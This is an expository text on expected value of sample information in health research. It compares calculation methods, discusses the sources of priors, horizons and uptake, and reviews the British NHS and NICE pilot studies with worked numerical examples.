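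Finding n₀ can itself require a nested simulation. Li, Jalal and Heath (2025), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*, replaced that step with a regression and tested it on seven kinds of data. The regression took under four minutes in every case, while the nested simulation took 3 to 285 minutes. In one test where the exact answer was 20, the regression gave 20.9 and an older shortcut gave 24.2.

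Moment matching still uses nested simulation, but only a small one. It assumes that the updated estimates have a distribution of the same shape as they would with perfect information about the inputs being studied, only narrower. To find how much narrower, the analyst simulates 30 to 50 studies, spread evenly over the plausible true values of those inputs, and measures how much variance in net benefit remains after each. In the invented trial, the prior variance is 1,000,000 and about 333,000 would remain. The difference, about 667,000, is the variance of the updated estimates, so their standard deviation is again £816. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2018), in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes*, give each simulated study a different size and fit a curve through the results, so the analyst can value a range of sizes with about as much computation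 as one size needs.

Moment matching with 50 studies and 1,000 draws for each needs 50,000 model runs, which is still a lot for a slow model. The method is also unreliable for studies from which the decision-maker would learn little, because it then has to estimate a small difference between two large variances. Kunst and colleagues advise using it when the EVPPI of the inputs being studied is at least 40% of the EVPI and the study has at least ten participants.

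### How the methods compared

Kunst and colleagues belong to the Collaborative Network for Value of Information (ConVOI), an international group of researchers who develop and apply these methods. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) reports the network's tests of all four methods on published models. For the first two models, the researchers used a nested simulation with 100,000 studies and 100,000 draws for each as the reference answer. They repeated each faster calculation 200 times to see how much it varied.

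The first model compared two chemotherapy treatments with different side effects. The proposed trial would measure six outcomes in 150 patients per arm. All four methods came close to the reference value, but only the 95% interval for moment matching contained it, partly because its estimates varied more between repeats.

The second concerned chronic pain. Its proposed study would send quality-of-life questionnaires to between 10 and 150 patients, of whom about 69% would reply. Again all the estimates were close, and the intervals for importance sampling and moment matching contained the reference at every sample size. Regression varied least, but it gave wrong answers when the data were summarized by the ordinary mean and variance of the patients' scores, so the analysts had to derive a less obvious pair of averages from statistical theory.

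The third model simulated screening for colorectal cancer, and the proposed study would test up to 1,500 people for early growths without randomising anyone. The model was too slow to calculate a reference value, so the methods could only be compared with each other. They broadly agreed, except that importance sampling gave a wrong answer for 1,500 participants.

| Minutes of computing | Nested Monte Carlo | Regression | Importance sampling | Gaussian approximation | Moment matching |
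|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 60,480 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Chronic pain | 223,200 | 12 | 86 | 22 | 2 |
| Colorectal cancer | Not run | 27 | 91 | 7 | 492 |

The nested simulations took the equivalent of 42 and 155 days on a single processor core because each estimate used ten billion model runs. Most analysts would therefore save less time than these figures suggest. If time is proportional to the number of runs, an ordinary nested simulation of 600,000 runs would take about four minutes for the chemotherapy model, though its estimate would be much noisier. The savings matter most for slow models. Moment matching took 492 minutes to run the colorectal model 250,000 times. At that speed, an ordinary nested simulation would take about 20 hours for one sample size and nearly a week for the eight that the network compared.

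No method was fastest for all three models, and Heath and colleagues think ease of use is a better basis than speed for choosing among them. The table leaves out the analyst's time, and the methods' inventors helped run the comparison. Someone new to the methods would probably take longer and make more mistakes.

Kunst and colleagues describe the skills each method requires. Regression requires experience with flexible regression models and summarising trial data. Importance sampling requires the analyst to write down and program the exact probability of the study's data. Moment matching requires specialist software for Bayesian updating, and the Gaussian approximation sometimes does too. Moment matching also requires the decision model itself, but an analyst can estimate EVSI with the other three methods using only the saved table of results.

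Analysts can run the regression in a free web tool, the Sheffield Accelerated Value of Information tool. They add the simulated study results to the table as extra columns and upload it. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* used this tool for its 24 trials of online weight-maintenance support.

### Simulating a realistic study

ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, issued guidance on these calculations in 2020. In *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, Rothery, Strong and colleagues make eight recommendations for good practice and advise analysts to choose a computing method that suits the decision problem. They describe the methods in general terms so that people can adapt them to other kinds of decision, including those in health systems that don't formally consider costs. A companion ISPOR report sets out seven steps,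 in which analysts do the EVPI test before calculating EVSI.

According to *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design*, Rothery and colleagues also recommend simulating a study's data with the eventual analysis in mind. This can change the result a good deal. If 30% of the patients in the invented 400-per-arm trial drop out at random and the trial costs the same, it has the precision of a trial with 280 per arm. EVSI falls from £135 to £118 per patient, and ENBS falls from £0.62 million to about £0.15 million.

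Two recent papers extend the regression method to less tidy data. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) covers realistic patterns of missing data. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026) covers studies in which doctors and patients choose the treatment, so the groups may differ in other ways that affect their health. An analyst who ignored these differences would overestimate how informative the study is.

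### Trials that can stop early

Many trials now include interim analyses, in which statisticians examine the data before recruitment ends and may stop the trial. To value such a trial, the analyst has to apply the stopping rule to every simulated data set. *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design* did this for a hypothetical trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke. It compared an ordinary trial of 292 patients with four designs that could stop early. Because trials often stop early on results that look favorable by chance, it also corrected the simulated estimates for the resulting bias.

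A design with one interim analysis had the highest ENBS in the main scenario, at £5.46 million against £5.22 million for the ordinary trial. This ranking is very weak evidence because the standard error of each EVSI was over £5 per patient, or about £1.5 million across the population, several times the gap between the two designs. The calculations used 5,000 rows and took five to seven hours. Cutting the error to a tenth would take roughly 100 times as many rows, or about three weeks of computing at the same speed.

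Statisticians can also use the value of information to decide when to stop a trial. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which they recalculate ENBS at each interim analysis and stop recruiting when the next batch of participants is no longer worth its cost. The paper's example compares vaccinating mothers with giving infants preventive treatment to protect the infants from respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of serious lung infection. In 10,000 simulated trials under each of two assumed scenarios, the trial ended with the better option 93.5% and 97.0% of the time.

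Looking only one batch ahead can lead to stopping a trial too soon, because two more batches may be worth their cost when one is not. But looking further ahead quickly becomes impractical. In the infant example, valuing the next batch took about five seconds, and allowing for one further batch after it took about three days. Both calculations led to the same decisions. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* describes an alternative that sets the stopping rule for the whole trial by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible decision. Dymock and colleagues object that such designs usually value the treatments from the trial's data alone, whereas a full decision model would also include other evidence.

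### Correct calculations from doubtful inputs

In all these tests, a method counts as accurate if it matches a slower calculation that uses the same model and prior distributions, so the tests cannot detect a bad prior. If an analyst gave the invented treatment a prior standard deviation of £500 instead of £1,000, the EVSI of the 400-per-arm trial would fall from £135 to about £5 per patient, even if it were computed exactly. The trial would no longer look worth its £3.1 million cost, because its estimated total value would be £0.13 million.

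*The performance of a Bayesian value-based sequential clinical trial design* shows the same dependence in a real trial of hydroxychloroquine for hand osteoarthritis. The analysts assumed a prior mean of zero for the drug's extra net benefit. With the other inputs fixed, a trial that could stop early was the best choice if the prior mean was between about −£12,000 and +£12,000. No trial was worth running if it was below −£16,000 or above +£16,000.

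Computing is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a funder of alignment research. The regression method would work the same way on a table of possible outcomes for AI systems as on a table about patients, provided someone could build the decision model and justify its probabilities.

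## Records and expert judgement: where the inputs come from

An EVSI calculation needs seven kinds of input, and a funder of alignment research would have to find a counterpart for each. Health researchers can look up some of them in hospital statistics or the study plan. The prior, the decision horizon and doctors' response usually depend on judgement, and changing any one of these can change whether a study looks worth its cost.

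| Input | Where health researchers usually get it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Current practice, treatment guidelines and the proposal itself | Fairly firm, unless a rival treatment is about to arrive |
| Prior for the treatment's effect | Earlier trials, pilot studies or experts | Often weak, because funders mostly want to test what nobody has tested |
| Link from the measured outcome to QALYs and costs | Published models, quality-of-life surveys and price lists | Good for short illnesses, weaker when effects appear years later |
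| Number of people affected | Disease registers and hospital statistics | Firm within one country |
| Decision horizon | An assumption, often between 5 and 20 years | Weak |
| The study's size, cost and delay | The funding application | Firm for size, less so for the speed of recruitment |
| How far practice will follow the result | An assumption, usually that everyone follows it | Weak |

Analysts also need a threshold and a discount rate, but health systems set both as a matter of policy.

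Leaving out a treatment option can make the rest of the analysis unreliable. If a third treatment is clearly better than both a new tablet and usual care, a trial comparing only those two should not change what the NHS buys, whatever its result.

*Constructing Relative Effect Priors for Research Prioritization and Trial Design* (Glynn, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of bladder cancer to value a trial of 616 patients that would measure how often the cancer came back. Patients in the model are free of recurrence, have had a recurrence, or have died. The model takes the effects of a recurrence on health and costs from published studies: 79% of patients survive the disease for five years afterwards, their care costs $17,727 a year instead of $5,585, and their quality of life is 0.96 instead of 0.997. Recurrence is partly a surrogate outcome here, meaning one that researchers measure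 in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker or easier to observe. If a treatment prevented recurrences without prolonging life, the model would overstate its benefit, and more data on recurrence would not reveal the mistake.

If a decision model already exists, Woods and colleagues suggest changing the measured outcome one step at a time and recording how health and costs change. If there is no model, they suggest asking experts to estimate the same relationship. An intervention's effect may not be the input most worth studying, as with the lung drug roflumilast. For HIV self-testing in Malawi, Woods and colleagues estimated that a one-year study of the programme's costs could avert 67,000 disability-adjusted life years. Research on outcomes could avert 12,000, and only if Malawi ran the programme at the same time.

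Counting patients mostly means finding the right records. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008), in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, needed the number of people eligible for a flu drug, a figure that varies greatly from year to year. They assumed 97,000 in an ordinary year and 487,000 in an epidemic every tenth year, an average of 136,000. Deciding whose patients to count is harder. Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues (2011), in *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*, point out that British analyses normally count only British patients, although doctors elsewhere can use the results. The United States has about five times as many people, so the same trial could look five times as valuable in an American analysis. Meltzer and colleagues see some justification for counting only one country's patients, since one country usually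 pays for the study, but they warn against comparing estimates from different countries.

### Priors for a treatment's effect

When several trials have compared the same treatments, analysts can combine them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which precise trials count for more. The average and its standard error can serve as the prior. But if the true effect differs between settings, the prior for a new setting has to be wider than that standard error implies. Suppose the average effect has a standard error of 0.1 and true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.3. The prior for a new setting should have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. An analyst who used 0.1 would make the prior less than a third as wide as it should be.

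According to *Use of a random effects meta‐analysis in the design and analysis*, most trials that NIHR's Health Technology Assessment programme had recently funded cited a systematic review, but researchers only occasionally used a meta-analysis to set the effect that their trial should be able to detect. There is often little evidence to combine, because the trial is proposed to fill a gap in it. Glynn, Nikolaidis and colleagues observe that funders typically choose between proposals when few or no trials have addressed the exact question.

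They propose learning from trials of other treatments. They took 743 publicly funded British and American trials, published between 1955 and 2009, from a review that had followed consecutive series of registered trials whether or not anyone published the results. A multilevel statistical model estimated how much true effects vary between trials within a disease area, and how much the average effects vary between areas. For areas with few trials, the model also uses data from the other areas, which pulls their averages towards the overall average. To get a prior for a new trial, the analyst draws a possible effect from the distribution for its disease area.

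For a cancer treatment added to standard care, the prior has a central hazard ratio of about 0.89, which means events such as recurrence happen about 11% less often per unit of time. The 95% range runs from 0.56 to 1.43, and the new treatment has about a one in three chance of being worse than the comparator. In mental health and neurological disease, new treatments were slightly worse than their comparators on average.

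Glynn and colleagues' estimate of the bladder cancer trial's value to American patients fell from $3.8 billion to $2.1 billion when they replaced a "noninformative" prior with one based on past trials. The noninformative prior treated almost every yearly risk of recurrence between 0% and 100% as equally likely. The prior from past trials put the risk with the new treatment at about 22%, and almost certainly between 15% and 33%, compared with 25% with standard care. A noninformative prior like this one inflates the value of research because it treats extreme effects as common.

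The method works only if the new trial resembles the old ones, apart from differences the model accounts for. This is a large assumption for a drug that works in a new way. About 88% of the comparisons in the data concerned cancer, and only five concerned the digestive system. Glynn and colleagues advise caution in using their priors as they stand, and recommend calculating a trial's value with several priors from different sources.

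A prior can be very wide even when an analyst has thought carefully about the question. In the doctoral thesis *Practical Methods to Support Research Prioritisation Decisions*, Glynn (2019) considered a proposed trial of early or late treatment to prevent blood clots after a brain injury. The prior ranged from early treatment lowering the share of patients who recover well by 33 percentage points to raising it by 31. As odds ratios, the top of this range is 23 times the bottom. The later prior for injuries spans about a tenfold range, although it rests mainly on six comparisons.

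Formal elicitation uses a structured procedure to turn experts' beliefs into a probability distribution. In one common version, each expert considers 100 patients on the new treatment and places 20 counters in boxes marked with possible numbers of relapses. A box with five counters gets a probability of one in four. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each expert's answers, and the experts may then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. Averaging the experts' distributions preserves their disagreement. If one expert expects about 30 relapses and another about 60, the combined prior has a peak at each number. Treating their distributions as results from independent studies would instead produce a narrow peak near 45, where neither expert put much probability.

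Experts and past trials can inform the same prior. Glynn and colleagues think it is probably best to show the experts the past results before they answer. An analyst can also treat the distribution from past trials as one more expert's opinion, although its weight is somewhat arbitrary. Another option is to update the experts' distribution with the one from past trials, or the reverse, but this counts some evidence twice if the experts already had the same trials in mind.

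People who propose a trial are often optimistic about the treatment, and their optimism can raise or lower EVSI. The invented treatment has an expected net benefit of £500 per patient, and a trial with 400 patients per arm is worth £135. If supporters estimated the net benefit at £1,500 instead, adoption would look so safe that the trial would be worth only about £11. For a treatment that the NHS would reject without a trial, optimism that moved the expected net benefit from −£1,500 to −£500 would raise the trial's value from about £11 to £135.

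Historical success rates can help correct expert judgement. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, found that cancer specialists had difficulty stating how uncertain they were about a proposed treatment. The researchers wrote an elicitation survey that included average results from a review of cancer trials between 1955 and 2006. They sent it to the whole committee for the disease, so that the answers would not come only from the team behind the proposal. For some trials, the researchers could instead base the prior on how often the group's earlier trials had met their goals. A success rate can correct estimates for proposals on average, but it cannot distinguish an unusually promising treatment from an ordinary one.

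### How long a result stays useful

Better treatments, new prices and other studies eventually make a trial's result irrelevant. Meltzer and colleagues note that analysts sometimes deal with this by counting benefits for only five to ten years, generally with little or no justification. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, call such horizons "seemingly arbitrary" and argue that they stand in for changes in technologies, prices and information. An analyst could model those changes directly.

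In a simplified example by Philips, Claxton and Palmer, the value of information about the whole decision could rise or fall over time. A price cut, for instance, can bring two treatments closer in cost-effectiveness and make the choice between them uncertain again. But the value of information about the inputs that a study could measure today tended to decline, so a funder who postpones a trial may find that it answers a less important question.

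The invented trial has a lower ENBS if its result becomes obsolete gradually than if it has a fixed horizon. With a ten-year horizon and results after three years, the 400-per-arm trial had an ENBS of £0.62 million. If there is instead a 10% chance after each year that some new treatment makes the result useless, the question still lasts ten years on average, with a half-life of about six and a half years, but ENBS falls to about £0.19 million. It falls because some of the expected benefit moves to distant years, which count for less after discounting.

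Records can replace some of the guesswork. *Historical Lifetimes of Drugs in England* fitted a statistical curve to the lifetimes of 455 drugs launched between 1981 and 2007, leaving out those with very low sales. The median lifetime was 46 years and the mean was 57. Under the study's assumptions, the total value of information is 21 times its value in a single year, compared with about 8 times for a ten-year horizon at a 3.5% discount rate.

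None of the drugs had been on sale for 46 years, so the median lifetime depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A drug can also stay on the market long after doctors stop regarding it as the first choice, or after another trial answers the question. The figures are therefore better evidence that a ten-year horizon can be too short than that a 50-year horizon is right. With a twenty-year horizon, the invented trial's ENBS would be about £4.6 million instead of £0.62 million.

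### Whether practice follows the evidence

EVSI normally assumes that after the study every patient gets the option with the highest expected net benefit. Doctors may choose another option because they have different incentives, do not know of the result or disagree with it. Fenwick and colleagues therefore distinguish the value of information, which is what better evidence would add if everyone always followed the evidence, from the value of implementation, which is what the health system would gain if everyone followed the existing evidence.

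Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the difference with orlistat, an obesity drug that NICE had recommended. On existing evidence and at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, orlistat had an expected net benefit of £163 per eligible patient. Only about half of eligible patients received it, so the health system obtained about £82 per eligible patient. Treating everyone eligible would add £81. Perfect information, if everyone then acted on it, would add another £24, taking the total to £187. They did the same calculation for zanamivir, a flu drug, and for the removal of healthy wisdom teeth, which NICE had advised against. They built all three models as simplified demonstrations of the method.

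| Treatment | Patients treated as the evidence advises | Value of perfect information | Value of perfect implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlistat | 50% | £2.0m | £6.8m |
| Zanamivir | 0.3% | £5.6m | £6.6m |
| Removal of healthy wisdom teeth | 20% | About zero | £5.7m |

There was little doubt that these patients' wisdom teeth should be left in, yet 80% of the patients were still having them removed. Another trial would have wasted money, but a campaign to change dentists' habits could have been worth up to £5.7 million. Payback models value research by the changes in practice it causes, so they would not separate the value of new evidence from the value of getting dentists to act on existing evidence.

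Research can change practice by itself. Fenwick and colleagues call the part of the value that arrives without further effort the "realizable" value of information. It is zero if nobody responds to the result. It can be negative if, for example, a trial strengthens the evidence that a drug works and doctors prescribe more of it, although it costs too much for the health benefit it provides.

For the invented trial, EVSI comes entirely from results that would persuade the NHS to return to usual care. If only half of patients switched back after such a result, the trial would be worth £1.86 million instead of £3.72 million, which is less than its £3.1 million cost. At least 83% would have to switch for the trial to break even. Analysts tend to leave uptake out. *Assessing the expected value of research* reports that the methods in practical use did not consider how a recommended study might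 affect it. *Value of Information Analysis for Patient Centered Outcomes Research Prioritization*, from PCORI, an American funder of research comparing treatments, warns that this omission overstates the value of research where behaviour does not change. It gives cancer screening and the treatment of low back pain as areas where people resist new evidence, and suggests that studies of why practice varies may deserve priority there over more trials.

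Estimating how practice will respond to new research is difficult. Fenwick and colleagues suggest looking at how practice changed after past publications, or eliciting a prior from experts. They also note that current use is uncertain, so a survey of current practice could have value of its own.

### Doubts about the model itself

A probabilistic analysis varies the numbers in a model but keeps its form. Structural uncertainty is doubt about that form, such as whether a benefit lasts after the trial ends or whether one relapse makes another more likely. Varying the inputs thousands of times cannot capture this uncertainty if every run uses the same assumption.

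Suppose a treatment has an expected net benefit of £1,500 per patient if its effect lasts for life, and −£500 if the effect fades after two years. In both versions of the model, uncertainty in the other inputs gives net benefit a standard deviation of £500. An analyst who uses only the first version will find that perfect information is worth about 19p per patient, and will conclude that research is pointless. Using only the second version gives £42. But if the two versions are equally likely, the treatment's expected net benefit is £500, and finding out which version is right would be worth £250 per patient, because the NHS would keep the treatment if the effect lasted and drop it if the effect faded. An analyst who leaves out this structural uncertainty will miss nearly all the value of research and favour the wrong study, because the NHS needs a longer follow-up.

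Analysts can include such a doubt by giving each version of the model a probability, or by turning the doubt into a number, such as the yearly rate at which the effect fades, and giving that number a prior. There are usually few data on these probabilities, so they too come from experts. No one can assign a probability to a version that nobody has thought of. Analysts often just repeat the calculation under different assumptions, which shows how much the answer changes but not how likely each answer is.

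### Methods that need less

Building and checking a full decision model can take longer than a funder has between receiving proposals and choosing among them. Meltzer and colleagues use the term "minimal modelling" for VOI analysis without a full model of the disease or the decision. This approach is possible when an earlier trial has measured an outcome that covers everything important, such as QALYs and costs for each patient.

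The analyst then estimates the uncertainty from the trial's patients. A computer draws patients at random from each arm, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, until the new sample is as large as the original. It calculates the average net benefit of each treatment in that sample and repeats the process thousands of times. These averages replace the table of model runs from a probabilistic analysis, and the analyst can calculate EVPI from them in the usual way.

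Minimal modelling works best when a treatment's effects appear within the length of a trial. Meltzer and colleagues applied it to antibiotics for acute sinusitis and to a drug combination for advanced pancreatic cancer. If a treatment affects quality of life at once but patients live for decades, the analyst can add a simple survival model from standard life tables. Repeated sampling captures only chance variation between patients, so any bias in the original trial carries over into the prior. In *Systematizing the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, Hoomans, Seidenfeld and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing between minimal modelling, full modelling and approaches that need less than either.

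A funder rarely has patient-level data for a new proposal. Glynn, Gc and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*, offer a method that uses nine pieces of information, most of which a funding application already reports:

- the main outcome of the trial
- how often that outcome occurs under current care, if it is an event such as death
- the estimated effect of the new treatment, with its uncertainty
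- the number of patients a year
- the smallest improvement that would justify any extra cost or side effects
- the cost of the study
- its duration
- the decision horizon
- the discount rate

Their free online tool, RANE, does the arithmetic. They demonstrate it on a successful application to NIHR for a £1.8 million trial of rehabilitation after surgery for torn shoulder tendons. Patients normally wear a sling for four weeks. In the new approach, they take it off and start moving the arm as soon as they feel able. The main outcome is a pain and disability score, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), twelve weeks after surgery.

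A pilot study found that scores were 5.5 points lower, and so better, with early movement. The 95% interval ran from 19.8 points better to 8.7 points worse. Glynn and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to this interval, which gives a 22% chance that early movement is worse. The expected loss from choosing early movement now is a little under one point per patient, or 8,584 points a year for the 9,000 people who have the operation.

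Glynn and colleagues assumed that the result would matter for 20 years, which raises the total to 123,467 points after discounting. The trial takes four and a half years to report, and excluding patients treated before then leaves 87,727 points. Dividing the cost of the trial by this number gives £21 per point avoided. A funder cannot easily compare that with, for example, £40,000 per death avoided in another trial, so they also estimated that one point is worth 0.00471 QALYs. At that value, the research costs about £4,500 per QALY gained, far below NICE's threshold.

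The method omits several inputs that a full EVSI calculation would include. One is the size of the trial, since these figures are EVPI. Omitting it matters little here, because a trial with 319 patients per arm would capture about 88% of the value of perfect information. This estimate assumes that the pilot, which had more than 35 patients per arm, had 36, and that scores vary as much in the full trial as in the pilot.

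The rapid method also accounts for uncertainty only in the main outcome. It includes side effects and costs only through the smallest worthwhile improvement, which Glynn and colleagues set at zero because they expected early movement to add no costs or side effects. If patients needed a six-point improvement to make the change worthwhile, the value of the research would nearly triple, to 249,555 points, because the two approaches would then be almost equally good. If they needed ten points, the value would fall to 112,250.

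Uptake is also missing, and it could matter more here than the trial. If every patient currently wears the sling for four weeks, switching to early movement on the pilot's evidence alone would avoid an expected 49,500 points a year (5.5 points for each of 9,000 patients), almost six times the value of perfect information. Surgeons may refuse to switch without a full trial, in which case the trial would also bring much of this benefit, but in Fenwick and colleagues' terms it is a gain from implementation.

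Every shortcut still needs a time horizon and a prior. Shortening the horizon from twenty years to ten raises the cost of the shoulder research from £4,500 to about £10,000 per QALY, which is still good value. The prior matters more. Glynn and colleagues treat the pilot's interval as the full range of reasonable belief, leaving out what trials of other treatments show about the usual size of effects. If the prior had the same average but were half as wide, the chance that early movement is worse would fall from 22% to about 7%. The trial would lose almost 90% of its value, and the research would cost about £40,000 per QALY, above the top of NICE's range.

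## Case studies: the British pilots and later applications

Two pilots in the early 2000s, one for the NHS Health Technology Assessment programme and one for NICE, tested whether VOI could help British committees set research priorities. Both calculated EVPI, the upper limit on what research could be worth, but not EVSI.

### Six weeks' work per topic

Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, describe the NHS pilot. The programme's three advisory panels picked promising topics from a long list of suggestions. Staff wrote a short summary of the evidence on each, about 45 a year, and a strategy group later decided which topics to offer to researchers. For the pilot, economists prepared VOI analyses on three subjects:

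- chest physiotherapy by hand, for asthma and for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)
- home testing for macular degeneration, which destroys central vision
- long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections

For each analysis, the team built a decision model, ran a probabilistic analysis of it, and calculated EVPI for the whole decision and for its main inputs. They had hoped for topics that already had a systematic review, an assessment written for NICE and a good published model. No topic had all three, and physiotherapy had none. The team still finished in time for the committees' meetings. Each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks, partly because collecting the evidence took time.

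Six weeks of salaries for each analysis would cost much less than a trial, but analysing all 45 topics a year would take 270 weeks of work, or about six full-time researchers. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues doubted that Britain had enough trained people, since NICE needed the same ones, and suggested analysing only some topics.

| Treatment and patients | EVPI over ten years at £30,000 per QALY | Most valuable thing to learn |
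|---|---|---|
| Massage or spinal manipulation, children with asthma at home | £14.5m | Effect of massage on lung function |
| Physical therapy, children in hospital with asthma | £1.2m | Effect on length of stay |
| Massage or spinal manipulation, adults with asthma | Zero | Nothing |
| Manual chest therapy, adults with COPD | Zero | Nothing |
| Home eye testing, patients with better sight at the start | £7.0m | QALYs after treatment |
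| Home eye testing, patients with worse sight at the start | £18.3m | QALYs after treatment |
| Long-term antibiotics, eight groups of children | £4.6m | Effect beyond six months |

An earlier review had found too little evidence to support or reject manual therapy for asthma, and had recommended larger trials. The pilot supported larger trials only for children. Parents can learn to massage a child for about £30, so even a small improvement in breathing is good value, at about £11,000 per QALY. Adults would need a physiotherapist, which raises the cost to over £200,000 per QALY. Doctors knew little about the effect of massage on either group, but no plausible trial result would have made massage for adults worth funding.

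The zeros in the table depend on how the team measured benefit. The trials reported many outcomes, but the team could link only one to quality of life: the volume of air a patient can breathe out in one second. They made the link for asthma with survey data on about 400 patients. If massage helps adults in ways this measure misses, research on it could have some value.

For the children with urinary infections, long-term antibiotics were almost certainly better value than treating each infection as it came. The open question was which antibiotic to use. EVPI was highest for three-year-old girls whose urine did not flow back towards the kidneys. For this group, learning the drugs' effects between six months and three years was worth £1.77 million, compared with £0.6 million for learning their effects in the first six months. Another six-month trial would therefore probably not have been good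 value for a funder. Ginnelly, Claxton and Sculpher presented this case in *Using value of information analysis to inform publicly funded research priorities* (2005) to show that the method was feasible.

### What the committees made of it

The 21 members of two NHS panels scored the exercise from 1 to 5. Nine gave the lowest score for how much the model had contributed to their decision, and only three gave a 4 or 5. They were somewhat more hopeful about later decisions, with eight giving a 4 or 5 for how helpful such models could be.

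The panel on diagnosis and screening did change a decision after seeing the analysis of home eye testing. Senior staff thought the careful re-examination of the research question might have caused the change, rather than the model or its figures. The panel's scores fit that explanation, as six of its ten members said the model had contributed nothing to their decision and none scored its contribution above 3.

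The staff also questioned whether the programme should spend extra money on fuller summaries of every topic, how the models allowed for biased trials, and whether members would find a result plausible if it contradicted their beliefs. The summaries and models tended to approach the same topic differently because separate people had prepared them. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues recommended producing the two together and letting panels ask for the model to be rerun under other assumptions.

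At NICE, the results went to a research and development committee that promoted topics to funders but did not pay for studies. It therefore had to persuade bodies such as the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, which were less familiar with VOI and relied on conventional significance tests. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues pointed out that NICE's appraisals had no single cost-effectiveness threshold, which made EVPI hard to compare across appraisals, and that its other programmes rarely produced decision models. They replied to sceptics that committee members who vote on research proposals are already doing a VOI analysis in their heads, without saying what they count as a benefit.

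Claxton and Sculpher (2006), in *Using value of information analysis to prioritise health research*, drew lessons from this British experience. They noted that decisions on treatments were based on increasingly explicit analysis, while funders chose research much less formally. Andronis reported in 2015 that funders still did not formally use VOI or payback models to set priorities.

### Stroke drugs and cervical screening

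For the NICE pilot, the researchers chose six recent assessments. Most already had a probabilistic model, and the teams that had written the assessments did the extra work. NICE had the results about five weeks after approving the project.

| Decision | EVPI, England and Wales | Where much of the value lay |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs to prevent clots after a stroke | £865m | Effects on deaths |
| The same drugs after a heart attack | £710m | Effects on deaths |
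| Anti-clotting drugs for acute coronary syndrome | £171m | Effects on deaths |
| Drugs to slow multiple sclerosis | £86m | Effects on progression, cost of care |
| Flu drugs for healthy adults | £67m | Quality of life during flu |
| Liquid-based cytology for cervical screening | £20m | How often healthy women test positive |
| Home testing for macular degeneration | £6m to £15m | Quality of life with and without treatment |

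The pilot's summary gives a range of £2.8 million to £865 million. The £2.8 million comes from an older analysis of cervical screening, based on a single group of 100,000 women. The £20 million in the table is based on 360,000 new women every year for ten years, which makes it more comparable with the figure for stroke.

The value for stroke is more than 40 times as high as for screening, although screening affects over three times as many people a year. This is because the value per person is £1,008 for stroke patients and only £7.38 for women screened. The stroke figure uses a threshold of £30,000 per QALY and the screening figure uses £20,000, but this difference accounts for only a small part of the gap.

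In liquid-based cytology, the laboratory receives the cells in preservative fluid instead of smeared on a slide. This cuts the share of unreadable samples from about 9% to 2%. In the updated model, with screening every five years, the gain over ordinary smears was less than one day of healthy life per woman, for an extra lifetime cost of about £5. A wrong choice between the two methods would therefore do little harm to any one woman.

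The options after a stroke were aspirin, clopidogrel, slow-release dipyridamole, and aspirin combined with dipyridamole. The combination looked best, but it had only a 53% chance of being the best value, and a wrong choice could lead to deaths. No trial had compared clopidogrel with the combination directly, so the analysts compared each with aspirin and combined the results, which made the estimate less certain than either comparison. For deaths from heart disease and stroke, the standard errors against aspirin were 0.073 for clopidogrel and 0.126 for the combination, on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the comparison between them is √(0.073² + 0.126²), or about 0.145, which is about twice the error for clopidogrel against aspirin.

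The £865 million is probably too high because it includes the drugs' possible effects on deaths from other causes, such as cancer. The trials had recorded slightly more of these deaths with clopidogrel and with the combination, but the differences could easily have been due to chance, and there was little medical reason to expect an effect. Leaving these effects out lowers the value to £691 per patient, or about £590 million in total. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues would have preferred a prior distribution centred on no effect, which would have given the weak trial data less influence. Both totals are far more than a trial would cost.

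NICE's draft guidance on the anti-clotting drugs had proposed studying clopidogrel in certain high-risk patients and comparing it with dipyridamole in stroke patients who could not take aspirin. The pilot supported a much broader study that would compare all the drugs directly and measure deaths from heart disease and stroke. It found that more data on costs, quality of life or patients' underlying risks would have no value on their own.

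For cervical screening, earlier recommendations included comparisons of rival products and research on how false positives affect women. The pilot suggested that the most useful topics were the cost of taking a sample and the new test's false-positive rate, worth £3.6 million. Better data on how the cancer progresses would probably not have been worth the cost of collecting them.

### How one case can be worth £20 million or £389 million

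Claxton, Eggington and colleagues concluded that structuring the decision, combining the evidence and describing the uncertainty were harder than the VOI calculations. Economists already have to do these three things to judge a treatment's cost-effectiveness, but mistakes in them can affect the estimated value of research far more than they affect the choice of treatment.

The clearest example is acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes some heart attacks. Philips and colleagues compared three ways of using a class of anti-clotting drugs with usual care. EVPI was £20 million over ten years at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY. They then added clopidogrel to the comparison. The best choice stayed the same, so NICE would have recommended the same treatment with either version of the model. But clopidogrel had a one in three chance of being better, and EVPI rose to £389 million.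 A research funder using the narrower version would have missed about 95% of the value of research and the need to study clopidogrel.

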